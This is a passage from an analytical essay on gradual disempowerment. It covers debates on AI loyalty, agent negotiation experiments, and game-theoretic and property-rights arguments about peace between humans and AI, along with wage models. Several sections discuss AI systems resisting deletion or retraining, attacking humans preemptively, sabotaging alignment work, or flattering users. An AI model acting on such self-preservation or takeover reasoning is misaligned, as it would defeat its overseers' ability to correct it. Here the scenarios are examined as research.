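Kulveit replied in the same discussion that people would rely on the state more than before, because both investment income and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. The dependence is not new, but Kulveit is right that it would grow, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing.

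Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson expects AI systems to produce most of what people read and watch, but people to decide what sells because they have the money. He thinks people harmed by manipulative media would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture largely creates the preferences that Davidson relies on to keep it in check. His example is anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but still influence political debate in a much richer country. Davidson points out that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners who profit from compulsive viewing have little reason to make their viewers wiser.

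### Giving up decisions to get better results

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a gain, and that refusing to do it could be a grave mistake. He thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving big decisions to them with leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old. He cares whether the decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide where to cut has more control over whether she recovers than one who insists on directing the operation.

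*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies a similar idea to politics. Aligned AI systems could represent people in public deliberations and lawmaking that affect them but that they can't follow themselves. The law would then respond to people's actual interests rather than, as it does now, to what elected representatives believe those interests are. The paper does not recommend that AI replace human participation altogether.

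A loyal system could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition very well. Their tracing condition is harder to meet, because loyalty alone does not give anyone the understanding needed to answer for the system. Here Davidson also sets aside the deception that worries Cotra and Ngo, and asks what would still go wrong if the systems were honest.

### Loyal to whom?

Kulveit mainly replies that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete until someone specifies whom it serves. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and resolved conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Davidson disagrees, and says that if AI systems worked that well, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

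Kulveit applies the same argument to government. If an AI system in the American government is loyal to the state in general, no particular person directs it, and officials end up approving whatever it produces. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. He also rejects the idea of a few dozen people controlling large states and companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than directs it.

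Davidson asks why a government's leaders would let its AI systems become loyal to the institution rather than to them, when they could see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asks why a system that really was loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

The second question is better, since many states do have written purposes that include their citizens' welfare. But those purposes conflict, and someone has to rank them. A health ministry that must both save lives and stay within its budget needs a person, or a procedure that people can change, to decide how much it will pay for a life-saving drug. If an AI system decides and no one can revise its decision, the ministry's formal purpose protects people only as well as the system interprets it.

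### An agent for every citizen

Ordinary people might stay in control if each had an AI representative that advised them, managed their money and argued for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such representatives. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that governments require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that those firms could compete to adapt the models to different users. Citizens would then not have to rely on the developer's idea of loyalty.

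Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that representatives would help but would not be enough. Companies and governments would have agents too. Anyone who expects otherwise has to explain why citizens would get AI while the institutions best able to afford it would not. Those institutions could also spend far more on computing power than citizens could.

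Kulveit argues that AI would give large companies a new kind of advantage over their customers, beyond the better lawyers they already have. Companies today rely on human thinking, so if a company's best idea comes from its cleverest employee, a clever customer has a chance. A customer with a cheap AI agent would have much less chance against a company running the best model at full power. Companies would also coordinate more easily than citizens, since their agents could share information and work to one plan, while citizens' agents would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state committed to its citizens' power.

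Readers offered two answers. One described a system in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful agent and the agents debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. That removes the inequality only if the government also prevents people and companies from using stronger agents elsewhere. The other was that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators.

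Kulveit complained that his group had too little funding to study how unequal agents bargain, but others have since studied it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human intervention once trading began. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

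People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly did not notice. They rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. This was a pilot among volunteers at one company, with small sums at stake, but it separates loyalty from ability well because nothing suggests that Haiku was less loyal.

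*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. If that holds in real shops, a company gains more from upgrading its sales agent than a customer gains from upgrading a shopping agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining in supply chains, had a more encouraging result. At least one side took a loss in 22.4% of the deals agreed by the weakest models, 0.6% of those agreed by mid-range models, and none of those agreed by the strongest. A decent minimum standard for agents' capability might therefore protect people from ruinous contracts, even if richer parties still got better prices.

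### Loyalty to one person at another's expense

Agents can also harm people they do not serve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They measured a person's influence by how much that person's actions *A* reveal about the state *S* three steps later, given the present state *s*. This is the mutual information *I*(*A*; *S* | *s*), which is zero if every action leads to the same result. They counted the bystander as disempowered if, over the whole run, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acts at random.

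Across 400 layouts, the trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on its abilities and which of two training objectives it had. Neither objective took the bystander into account. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant trained to infer the user's goal and help achieve it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, while the one trained to increase the user's own influence did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

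They then trained an assistant to increase the influence of both people. In the layouts where the one-sided assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. These are toy worlds, and the simulated bystander never learns to avoid the assistant or fight back. Still, the results support the general claim in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a whole. The results do not show people in general losing control to AI, because the user often gained what the bystander lost.

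### A voter, a company and a ministry

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre near a town. The company, a voter in the town and the energy ministry each have a perfectly loyal AI agent that never lies to its user or pursues goals of its own.

The company needs to run a cable across the voter's land. Its agent is stronger than hers, so it will probably pay less for the land than it would if the agents were equally strong. But she can refuse to sell, and her agent can tell her how much the cable is worth to the company. Her legal right to refuse protects her more than her agent's skill does, because it limits how far the company can push down the price.

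The company also needs the consent of more than half of the 40,000 households nearby, and it offers $500 to each household that signs. The data centre would cost each household $3,000 in noise and more expensive water. A single signature will almost never decide whether the project goes ahead, so every agent correctly tells its user to take the money. All the households sign, so the company gets its consent and each household ends up $2,500 worse off. Together they lose $100 million, while the company pays $20 million for a project that might earn it $60 million.

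The households could win if their agents made binding promises to refuse as long as 20,000 households did the same. Each household would still be tempted to take the $500 and let others refuse, so the pact would need enforcement. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper made the general point that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour.

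Finally, the ministry has to grant a permit. If its agent is loyal to the minister, the minister's wishes prevail. If the agent is loyal to the ministry's mandate of securing the energy supply, it may recommend whatever expands the grid, and the minister may find it hard to refuse. If it is loyal to a statute that gives residents a right to a reasoned answer, the ministry has to give the voter one. Even a perfectly loyal agent doesn't settle which of these three it should be loyal to, so people have to decide that before they switch it on.

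### Power for a few people

The winners in the example are the company's owners and perhaps a minister, all of them human. Davidson thinks this is typical. He finds the dynamics in the paper much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs than of how everyone could. The elite wouldn't need to stage a coup, because they could let markets run. He guesses, from intuition and not a model, that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Someone who put those at 20% would put total disempowerment with aligned AI at about 2%.

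One of the paper's authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst alternatives, and Davidson agreed and qualified his summary. For most people the two outcomes may also feel much the same, because a citizen with no influence over her government gains little from knowing that someone else has some. The difference still matters when choosing remedies, since limits on what AI systems may decide would do little against a small group that those systems obey.

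Davidson argues that the elite would keep control because they would be few and well informed. He expects a few dozen people to run the leading governments and AI companies. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were heading for disaster. His critics answered that the elite might still fail to coordinate, partly because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. They also argued that people might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Each person who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, since they would need power now to have any later.

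Davidson replied that this bargain involves misalignment, since the person could have handed control to an AI that represented their interests. The critic disagreed, because the AI does what its owner chose, and the owner chose the short term. They disagree partly because "alignment" can mean obeying the owner, in which case an aligned system can help its owner give up control, or serving the owner's lasting interests, in which case it should at least argue against the bargain. The critic added that he was more worried that safe systems would perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition would keep people from using them even if they existed.

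David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, is more pessimistic than Davidson but partly agrees with him. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But he said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting a small income from the machine economy forever. He also said he thought the most likely future was some gradual disempowerment followed by an alignment failure or a faster takeover, which is close to Davidson's claim that misalignment causes most of the damage.

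### Whether half-aligned systems would last

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Davidson doubts that this state would last, because people could set millions of these systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Systems loyal enough to make progress would produce better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress still. If the systems were disloyal enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

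He allows for exceptions. Systems might do only what earns them a good rating, without helping much or sabotaging anything. Or companies might know how to build truthful systems but not sell them, because customers prefer flattery and governments prefer advisers who justify their policies. Davidson tried to make the strongest case for this second scenario and found it more convincing than he expected, though still unlikely. AI systems have to be truthful wherever users can check them, and he thinks this might carry over to matters they can't check. Großmann raises a different problem, that AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them, so each generation could satisfy its users while those values drift.

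Davidson also infers that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help. Waiting is safe only if people can still change course by then. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each delegation to make the next one harder to refuse, and Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before people lose their practical power. A loyal agent could warn its user that time to act was running out, but the warning would be of little use if she had already lost her bargaining power.

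## The case that law protects people who no longer lead

People who have lost their bargaining power can still have legal rights. Retired people do little paid work and could not win a fight against the young, yet in most countries they keep their savings and live on them. Some writers expect humanity to retire similarly. They accept that AI systems will lead the economy, and a few accept that human work may become worthless, but they deny that poverty or extinction must follow.

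In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson likens living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer their new neighbours, so they mostly need neighbours who obey the law and respect property. Hanson argues that if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

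The condition gives the robots a reason to preserve the law. They could repeal a special law for humans without harming themselves, but weakening the law that settles their own disputes would harm them too. The comparison with retirees is too favorable in another respect, because a retiree who dislikes a country's new laws can move abroad and humanity could not.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses *peaceful disempowerment* to mean that AI systems come to hold most wealth and influence through lawful work and trade, without a violent takeover. He also compares humanity in that position with retirees, who live on assets that other voters could vote to take but mostly leave alone. But retirees are protected partly because they can vote, have children who care about them, and belong to a group that nearly every worker expects to join. The last protection could carry over to a world run by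 AI, provided that AI systems also expect to become obsolete one day.

### Why present law rewards attack

Hanson describes what people should want from the robots, but the robots would still need a reason to comply. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law gives them a reason to do the opposite. They consider moderately powerful AI systems that might escape human control but could not count on winning a war. These systems have goals somewhat different from people's and can predict what people will do.

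The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner has good reason to delete a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals and replace it with one that shares 80%. The system has no time or money of its own to pursue its other goals. If it resists deletion, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner. A system that foresees this has reason to disable people first, which gives people who expect it a reason to act against the system even sooner.

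Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs, much as theorists of war treat countries as single players. For humans, "attack" covers shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AIs. For the AIs, it covers anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. A player that chooses "ignore" pursues its own projects. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

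| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the humans do. The game is symmetrical, so attacking is the humans' dominant strategy too. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

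Other assumptions would produce a different game. If war were so destructive that a lone attacker ended up with only 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right against deletion helps only if the payoffs happen to be favourable. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a system with that right gets 1,500 by obeying an owner who exploits it, while humans get 3,500. The system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. But if a one-sided attack in the original game yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough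 for both sides, because the system would still need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The right also lacks credibility, because whatever it gives the system comes at humans' expense, so they would always be tempted to withdraw it.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights and also pursue their own goals.

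A sale between two strangers without courts has the same structure as the war game, with smaller numbers. If both are honest, each gets 3. If one takes the goods or the money and gives nothing back, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Cheating is the dominant strategy, so no sale takes place. When a court can make the cheat pay damages, the payoff from cheating an honest partner falls to 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain.

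If an AI system had contract rights, it could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, and a court could enforce the agreement. Courts could not enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other, because the courts might not survive a breach.

A payoff of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. In the long run, the game looks like this:

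| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attack is no longer dominant, because the best response to a side that trades is now to trade. But the best response to an attacker is still to attack, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Each side therefore has to believe that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, as a public signal of human intentions that requires some sacrifice to send. The number of exchanges also has to be open-ended. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would plan to attack then, which would give each a reason to attack earlier, before the other did.

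The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. In their simple version, a gain in ten years counts as much as a gain today, and they say that discounting later gains would generally mean only that more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, trade that goes on forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a player would have to value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today. A system that expected people to revoke its rights next year would value later trade much less than that, and no number of daily exchanges would be enough. Trading thousands of times a day would make the requirement much easier to meet.

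They also fix the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich the two sides become. In practice, years of profitable trade would leave more to seize. Past gains would not restrain an attacker, so peace would always depend on the value of future trade.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the general idea. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies concern groups of people with similar abilities, each with goods or work that the other wants. Salib and Goldstein say their scheme fails once AI systems have nothing to gain from human labour. They expect that point to come late, if at all, because even a far superior system might gain by leaving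 lesser tasks to people.

Another of their examples shows how much the weaker side might get from peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than 40%. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from fighting, and people could expect 4%. Both sides would still gain from peace, but people might have to settle for a little over 4%. The law could stay stable while the people it protected owned a shrinking share of the world's resources.

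### Why AI might protect owners it does not need

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also wants AI systems to earn wages and own property, but his argument is meant to hold even if human work is no longer useful. People could then live entirely on income from land, shares and bonds. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he estimates at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war, so neither the law nor Alaska's strength explains why they leave that wealth alone. Assadi thinks they do so partly out of affection for fellow Americans but mainly out of fear. If Alaskans lost their property, owners in every other state would wonder whether they were next,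 and people who expect to lose what they build have little reason to build it. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans produced nothing.

Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence that expropriation ruins economies. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops and banned private trade. He told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war accounts for some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone who was producing anything, whereas AI systems that expropriated humans would be taking it from people who produced nothing.

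Filan pressed this objection, saying that an Ohioan can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but a highly productive AI system might see a clear difference between itself and idle humans. Assadi answered by distinguishing weak, medium and strong AI systems. The weak systems are useful today but can expect better ones to replace them. If they help establish that owners lose their property when they stop being useful, they will eventually lose their own. The argument requires only that AI systems expect to still own something when they become obsolete, not that they care about humans.

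Filan then supposed that the best systems did 60% of the work and faced no risk of being replaced. Assadi replied that they would still depend on weaker systems, which might strike or demand higher wages if property became less secure. Filan pointed out that the best systems could seize the weaker systems' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi thought the weaker systems could destroy their own data centres first, and that small, cheap systems might always be the best choice for simple jobs. Both considered the security of the computers an open question. Assadi's answer therefore depends on the best systems continuing to need weaker ones.

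He also claims that wages for AI would encourage companies to solve alignment, since a company could recover its training costs only if its systems chose to give it their pay. Filan objected that a company able to train its systems to be that generous could presumably train them to do whatever else it wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed that they would matter much less if alignment were certain to last. But he expects AI systems' values to drift over the generations, and he wants property law in place before the systems stop being loyal.

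### The rules that AI systems might prefer

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, meaning a rule that everyone follows because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. AI systems would drop it if another rule served them better and they could all switch together. He considers three alternatives:

- Only a single superintelligent system has property rights.
- Only agents with superhuman skill at coordination have them.
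- Only AI systems have them, simply because they are AI systems.

The first would require one system to outgrow the whole economy before it had any equals. Assadi estimates the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress gradually dies out. He gives roughly even odds that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But the number of chips and the amount of data were also growing during that period, and the supply of chips would be fixed in a sudden explosion. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, a personal judgment based on data he calls extremely noisy.

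He expects a slow transition instead, because AI systems and people are good at different tasks. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, AI systems could solve mathematical olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. People and AI systems would therefore work together for some time under the same property law. Such gaps in ability are good evidence that this period will happen, but poor evidence of how long it will last, because developers can close them quickly.

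The second alternative, in which the best coordinators exclude everyone else, is harder to dismiss. Assadi argues that even fully rational agents have trouble making agreements, because they hide what they know and cannot bind their future selves. AI systems could show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They could also jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it. He therefore expects AI systems to coordinate better than people but not perfectly.

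He adds that large differences in skill do not normally lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his cart. The comparison is weak because police and courts protect the seller. If AI systems ran the police and the courts, his safety would depend on whether their goals still included protecting him.

Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs even though pigs try to avoid being killed. If fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people might already treat animals better in the hope that future AI would treat people well. Assadi replied that animals do not respect any such rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about future AI, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. The reply is reasonable, but his argument still lacks a clear case of a dominant group sparing a useless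 one out of fear for its own future.

Perfect coordination among AI systems would defeat Assadi's argument, because there would be no other independent owners to frighten. Salib and Goldstein need not assume many independent systems, because their model treats AIs as one player, and they note that copies with identical goals might really act as one. But they warn that AI systems able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves could undermine the incentives for peace, so they would not give AI systems a right to reproduce. Their argument also requires that people be useful, which Assadi's does not. Neither argument would protect anyone if a single system, or a perfectly united group, had no use for human labour.

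### A property system without humans

Assadi's third alternative would give every AI system secure property and humans none. A weak AI system would then have less reason to think it would lose its property next, since the law would draw the line between humans and AI. Assadi asks why AI systems would draw the line there. Most natural divisions do not lead to war, and future conflicts might set one mixed group of people and AI systems against another. He thinks AI systems would be much more tempted to draw that line if people kept them as slaves, and he points to the massacre of French people in Haiti in 1804, after a slave revolt. Giving AI systems rights would remove this shared grievance.

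This makes exclusion less likely, but it does not show that exclusion would endanger every other owner. When Filan asked what people would still own, Assadi compared the future loss of ownership of AI systems with the abolition of slavery, after which people kept their other property. The United States abolished slavery mostly without compensating slaveholders, and Americans went on buying land and investing in factories. Abolition corrected an injustice, which expropriating humanity would not do, but it still shows that owners can tolerate losing one kind of property if they believe the loss will stop there.

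Assadi also points to conquest, arguing that stronger societies have rarely taken everything from weaker ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and, as he told Filan, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The Mongols considered turning China into pasture but taxed the Chinese instead. Still, the conquered lost power over their own countries, and what royal families kept is weak evidence of how ordinary people fared.

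The Cherokee came closer to the position Assadi wants for humanity. They had treaties with the United States and adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson had encouraged such farming so that they would need far less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson's government broke the agreements and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even in selfish terms, because it gave other tribes reason to fight rather than negotiate. Yet American property law survived, and the new owners held the land securely under it.

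Assadi described Jefferson's policy to Filan as a partly coerced sale that might have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land. He called it economically rational but did not claim it was just. The policy is also a warning, because AI systems might likewise find it irrational to take everything people own and still take nine-tenths of it.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the hardest case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, its small population gradually lost many technologies, though he acknowledges that scholars dispute how many. British colonists fought the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Some of their descendants are alive today. Assadi considers this the most plausible case of a total expropriation that left those who carried it out better off.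 He thinks it differs from the future he expects because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a legal system.

Assadi agreed with Filan that the gap between humans and AI may eventually be that large. If it is, his case rests on the shared legal system, but the Cherokee had gone a long way towards joining one. Filan also worried about chain reactions, because once someone has broken the rule against expropriation, others have less reason to keep it. He suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Assadi's argument needs many AI systems so that none can act alone, but adding systems also raises the chance that one will break the rule. Assadi answered that the others might police the offender, as the United States should have policed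 the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as extinction or human slavery at around 5–10% even if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Most of the remaining risk comes from a sudden leap by one AI system or a tightly coordinated group, and he says property rights would be little help against that.

### What people would give up

This position almost entirely accepts disenfranchisement, one of the three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes. Hanson expects people to watch without playing a central role. Assadi told Filan that AI systems will probably come to control most property whatever people do, because the systems will earn more and invest their earnings. People could still decide how to use what they owned, but they would have little influence over the direction of civilisation.

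The law is mainly meant to prevent incapacitation. People who own land and can buy food and energy can go on building good lives, even among much richer neighbours. But they need to own enough to do so, and their share could shrink even if nobody stole from them.

It is less clear whether people would escape domination. Salib and Goldstein note that non-citizens in the United States can own property and enforce contracts, although they cannot vote in federal elections. Governments seldom tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein use the example to ask whether AI systems need political rights, but it could one day describe the position of humans. People would then be safe because robbing them would be unprofitable. On Pettit's account of freedom, that is not enough, because they would have no reliable way to control those who could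 rob them.

Political power can also change hands while property law stays in force, as it did in Hawaii in 1887. Private property had made the sugar planters rich, so they had no need to abolish it. Secure land titles could not have protected Native Hawaiians' right to vote.

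## The case that AI will not dominate every part of the economy

The three answers so far mostly start from the premise that AI systems will do nearly all valuable work better than people, and differ on what would follow. A fourth answer is that AI may not take over so much of the economy. Some economists argue that people would still have paid work even if machines did everything better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, while people spend more and more of their working time controlling it.

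The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some work would remain for people even if machines could do it better. Using the machines for other tasks may be more valuable, customers may prefer to deal with a person, and people may think it wrong to give certain tasks to a machine.

### Why the better worker does not take every job

The idea that machines may be better used on other tasks rests on *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Susskind's example is the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not take up knitting even if he is the world's fastest knitter, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour's pay as a footballer.

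Suppose a laboratory sells packages of 20 analyses and one phone call to explain them, at $30 a package. In an hour, an AI server can do 100 analyses or make ten calls, while a person can do one analysis or make five calls. The server is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make one call, it could do ten analyses. A person could do only a fifth of an analysis in the time they take to make a call.

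With ten servers and ten people, the laboratory earns the most when the servers do all the analyses and the people make all the calls. It then completes 50 packages and earns $1,500 an hour. Without the people, the servers would have to spend a third of their time on calls, and the laboratory would complete about 33 packages and earn $1,000 an hour. The ten people therefore add $500 an hour, or $50 each, even though a server outperforms them at everything they do.

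The example also shows what limits people's pay. A server could make a person's five calls in half an hour. If a server rents for $100 an hour, the laboratory will pay a caller at most $50, because above that, renting another server would be cheaper. If the rent falls to $10, the limit falls to $5. Comparative advantage means people have something useful to do, but it doesn't mean they can live on the pay. Susskind makes the same reservation. In some of his models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. More optimistic models depend on the economy continually creating new tasks at which people have the advantage.

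### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

Machines have mostly raised wages in the past, which is a common reason for expecting AI to do so too. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes an economy in which cheaper computers first raise wages and later reduce them. Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

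*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Because the inputs multiply each other, more ordinary computers make each hour of labour more valuable. But labour (*L*) can come from people (*H*) or from machines intelligent enough to replace them (*U*), so *L* = *H* + *U*. These machines only add to human labour, as more job applicants would.

At first, intelligent machines cost more than the people they could replace, so nobody builds them. Companies buy ordinary computers as their prices fall, and wages rise with output per person. The laboratory goes through a similar phase. With five servers it needs only five callers, and with ten it needs ten. If it then adds more servers without hiring more callers, some of the servers have to make calls.

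Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to build, investors buy them until the machines earn no more than ordinary computers. People doing the same work can't earn more than the machines, so their wages fall with computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, so do the wages, which could fall below what a person needs to survive.

Meanwhile the economy grows much faster. Hanson's model gives a yearly growth rate of

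*g* = (*a* + α*n* + γ*c*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the improvement in general technology, *n* is population growth and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall. He uses deliberately conservative values: 1% for *a*, 1.5% for *n*, about 35% for *c*, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for α, β and γ. These give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines replace human labour, its weight of 0.25 moves from α to γ, because labour now gets cheaper as computers do. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

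Wages in this model depend heavily on whether some customers continue to want services that only people can provide, perhaps because being served by a real person confers status. If such services keep a weight of only 0.05 in production, the economy still doubles every 27 months. Wages then rise with output per person, by about 30% a year on Hanson's figures, instead of collapsing.

In the model, a long period of rising wages is also a poor guide to the future. In a version with many types of jobs, machines could go from doing 25% of them to doing 75% in four years. That assumes, among other things, that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year. Growth has not yet come close to such rates, although Hanson cited a projection from past trends, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025.

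### Work survives, but labour's share disappears

Wages fare better in a more recent model, though workers still receive almost none of total income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace human labour at every task, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. He gives producing food and energy, delivering goods and keeping order as likely examples. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price doesn't rise without limit. He suggests that the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

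This distinction explains why people and AI don't specialise forever, as a quick reading of Ricardo might suggest they would. If the laboratory still has ten people, and its 20 servers only do analyses, it produces 2,000 analyses an hour but makes only 50 calls. Half of the analyses are useless because nobody explains them, so the laboratory assigns some servers to calls. Restrepo proves that companies eventually automate all bottleneck work in this way, although people may keep doing some of it alongside the machines.

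From then on, human labour simply adds to computing. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns *A* times the computing needed to replace them at their most computationally demanding task. Supplementary work doesn't escape the limit. Companies leave such a job to people only because people do it for less than it would cost to automate.

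In the laboratory, ten callers do as much work as five servers. With 20 servers, the laboratory earns $2,500 an hour and pays $500 of it in wages, or 20%. With 995 servers, it earns $100,000 an hour and still pays $500 in wages, or 0.5%. Nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut, but almost all the income goes to the owners of the servers.

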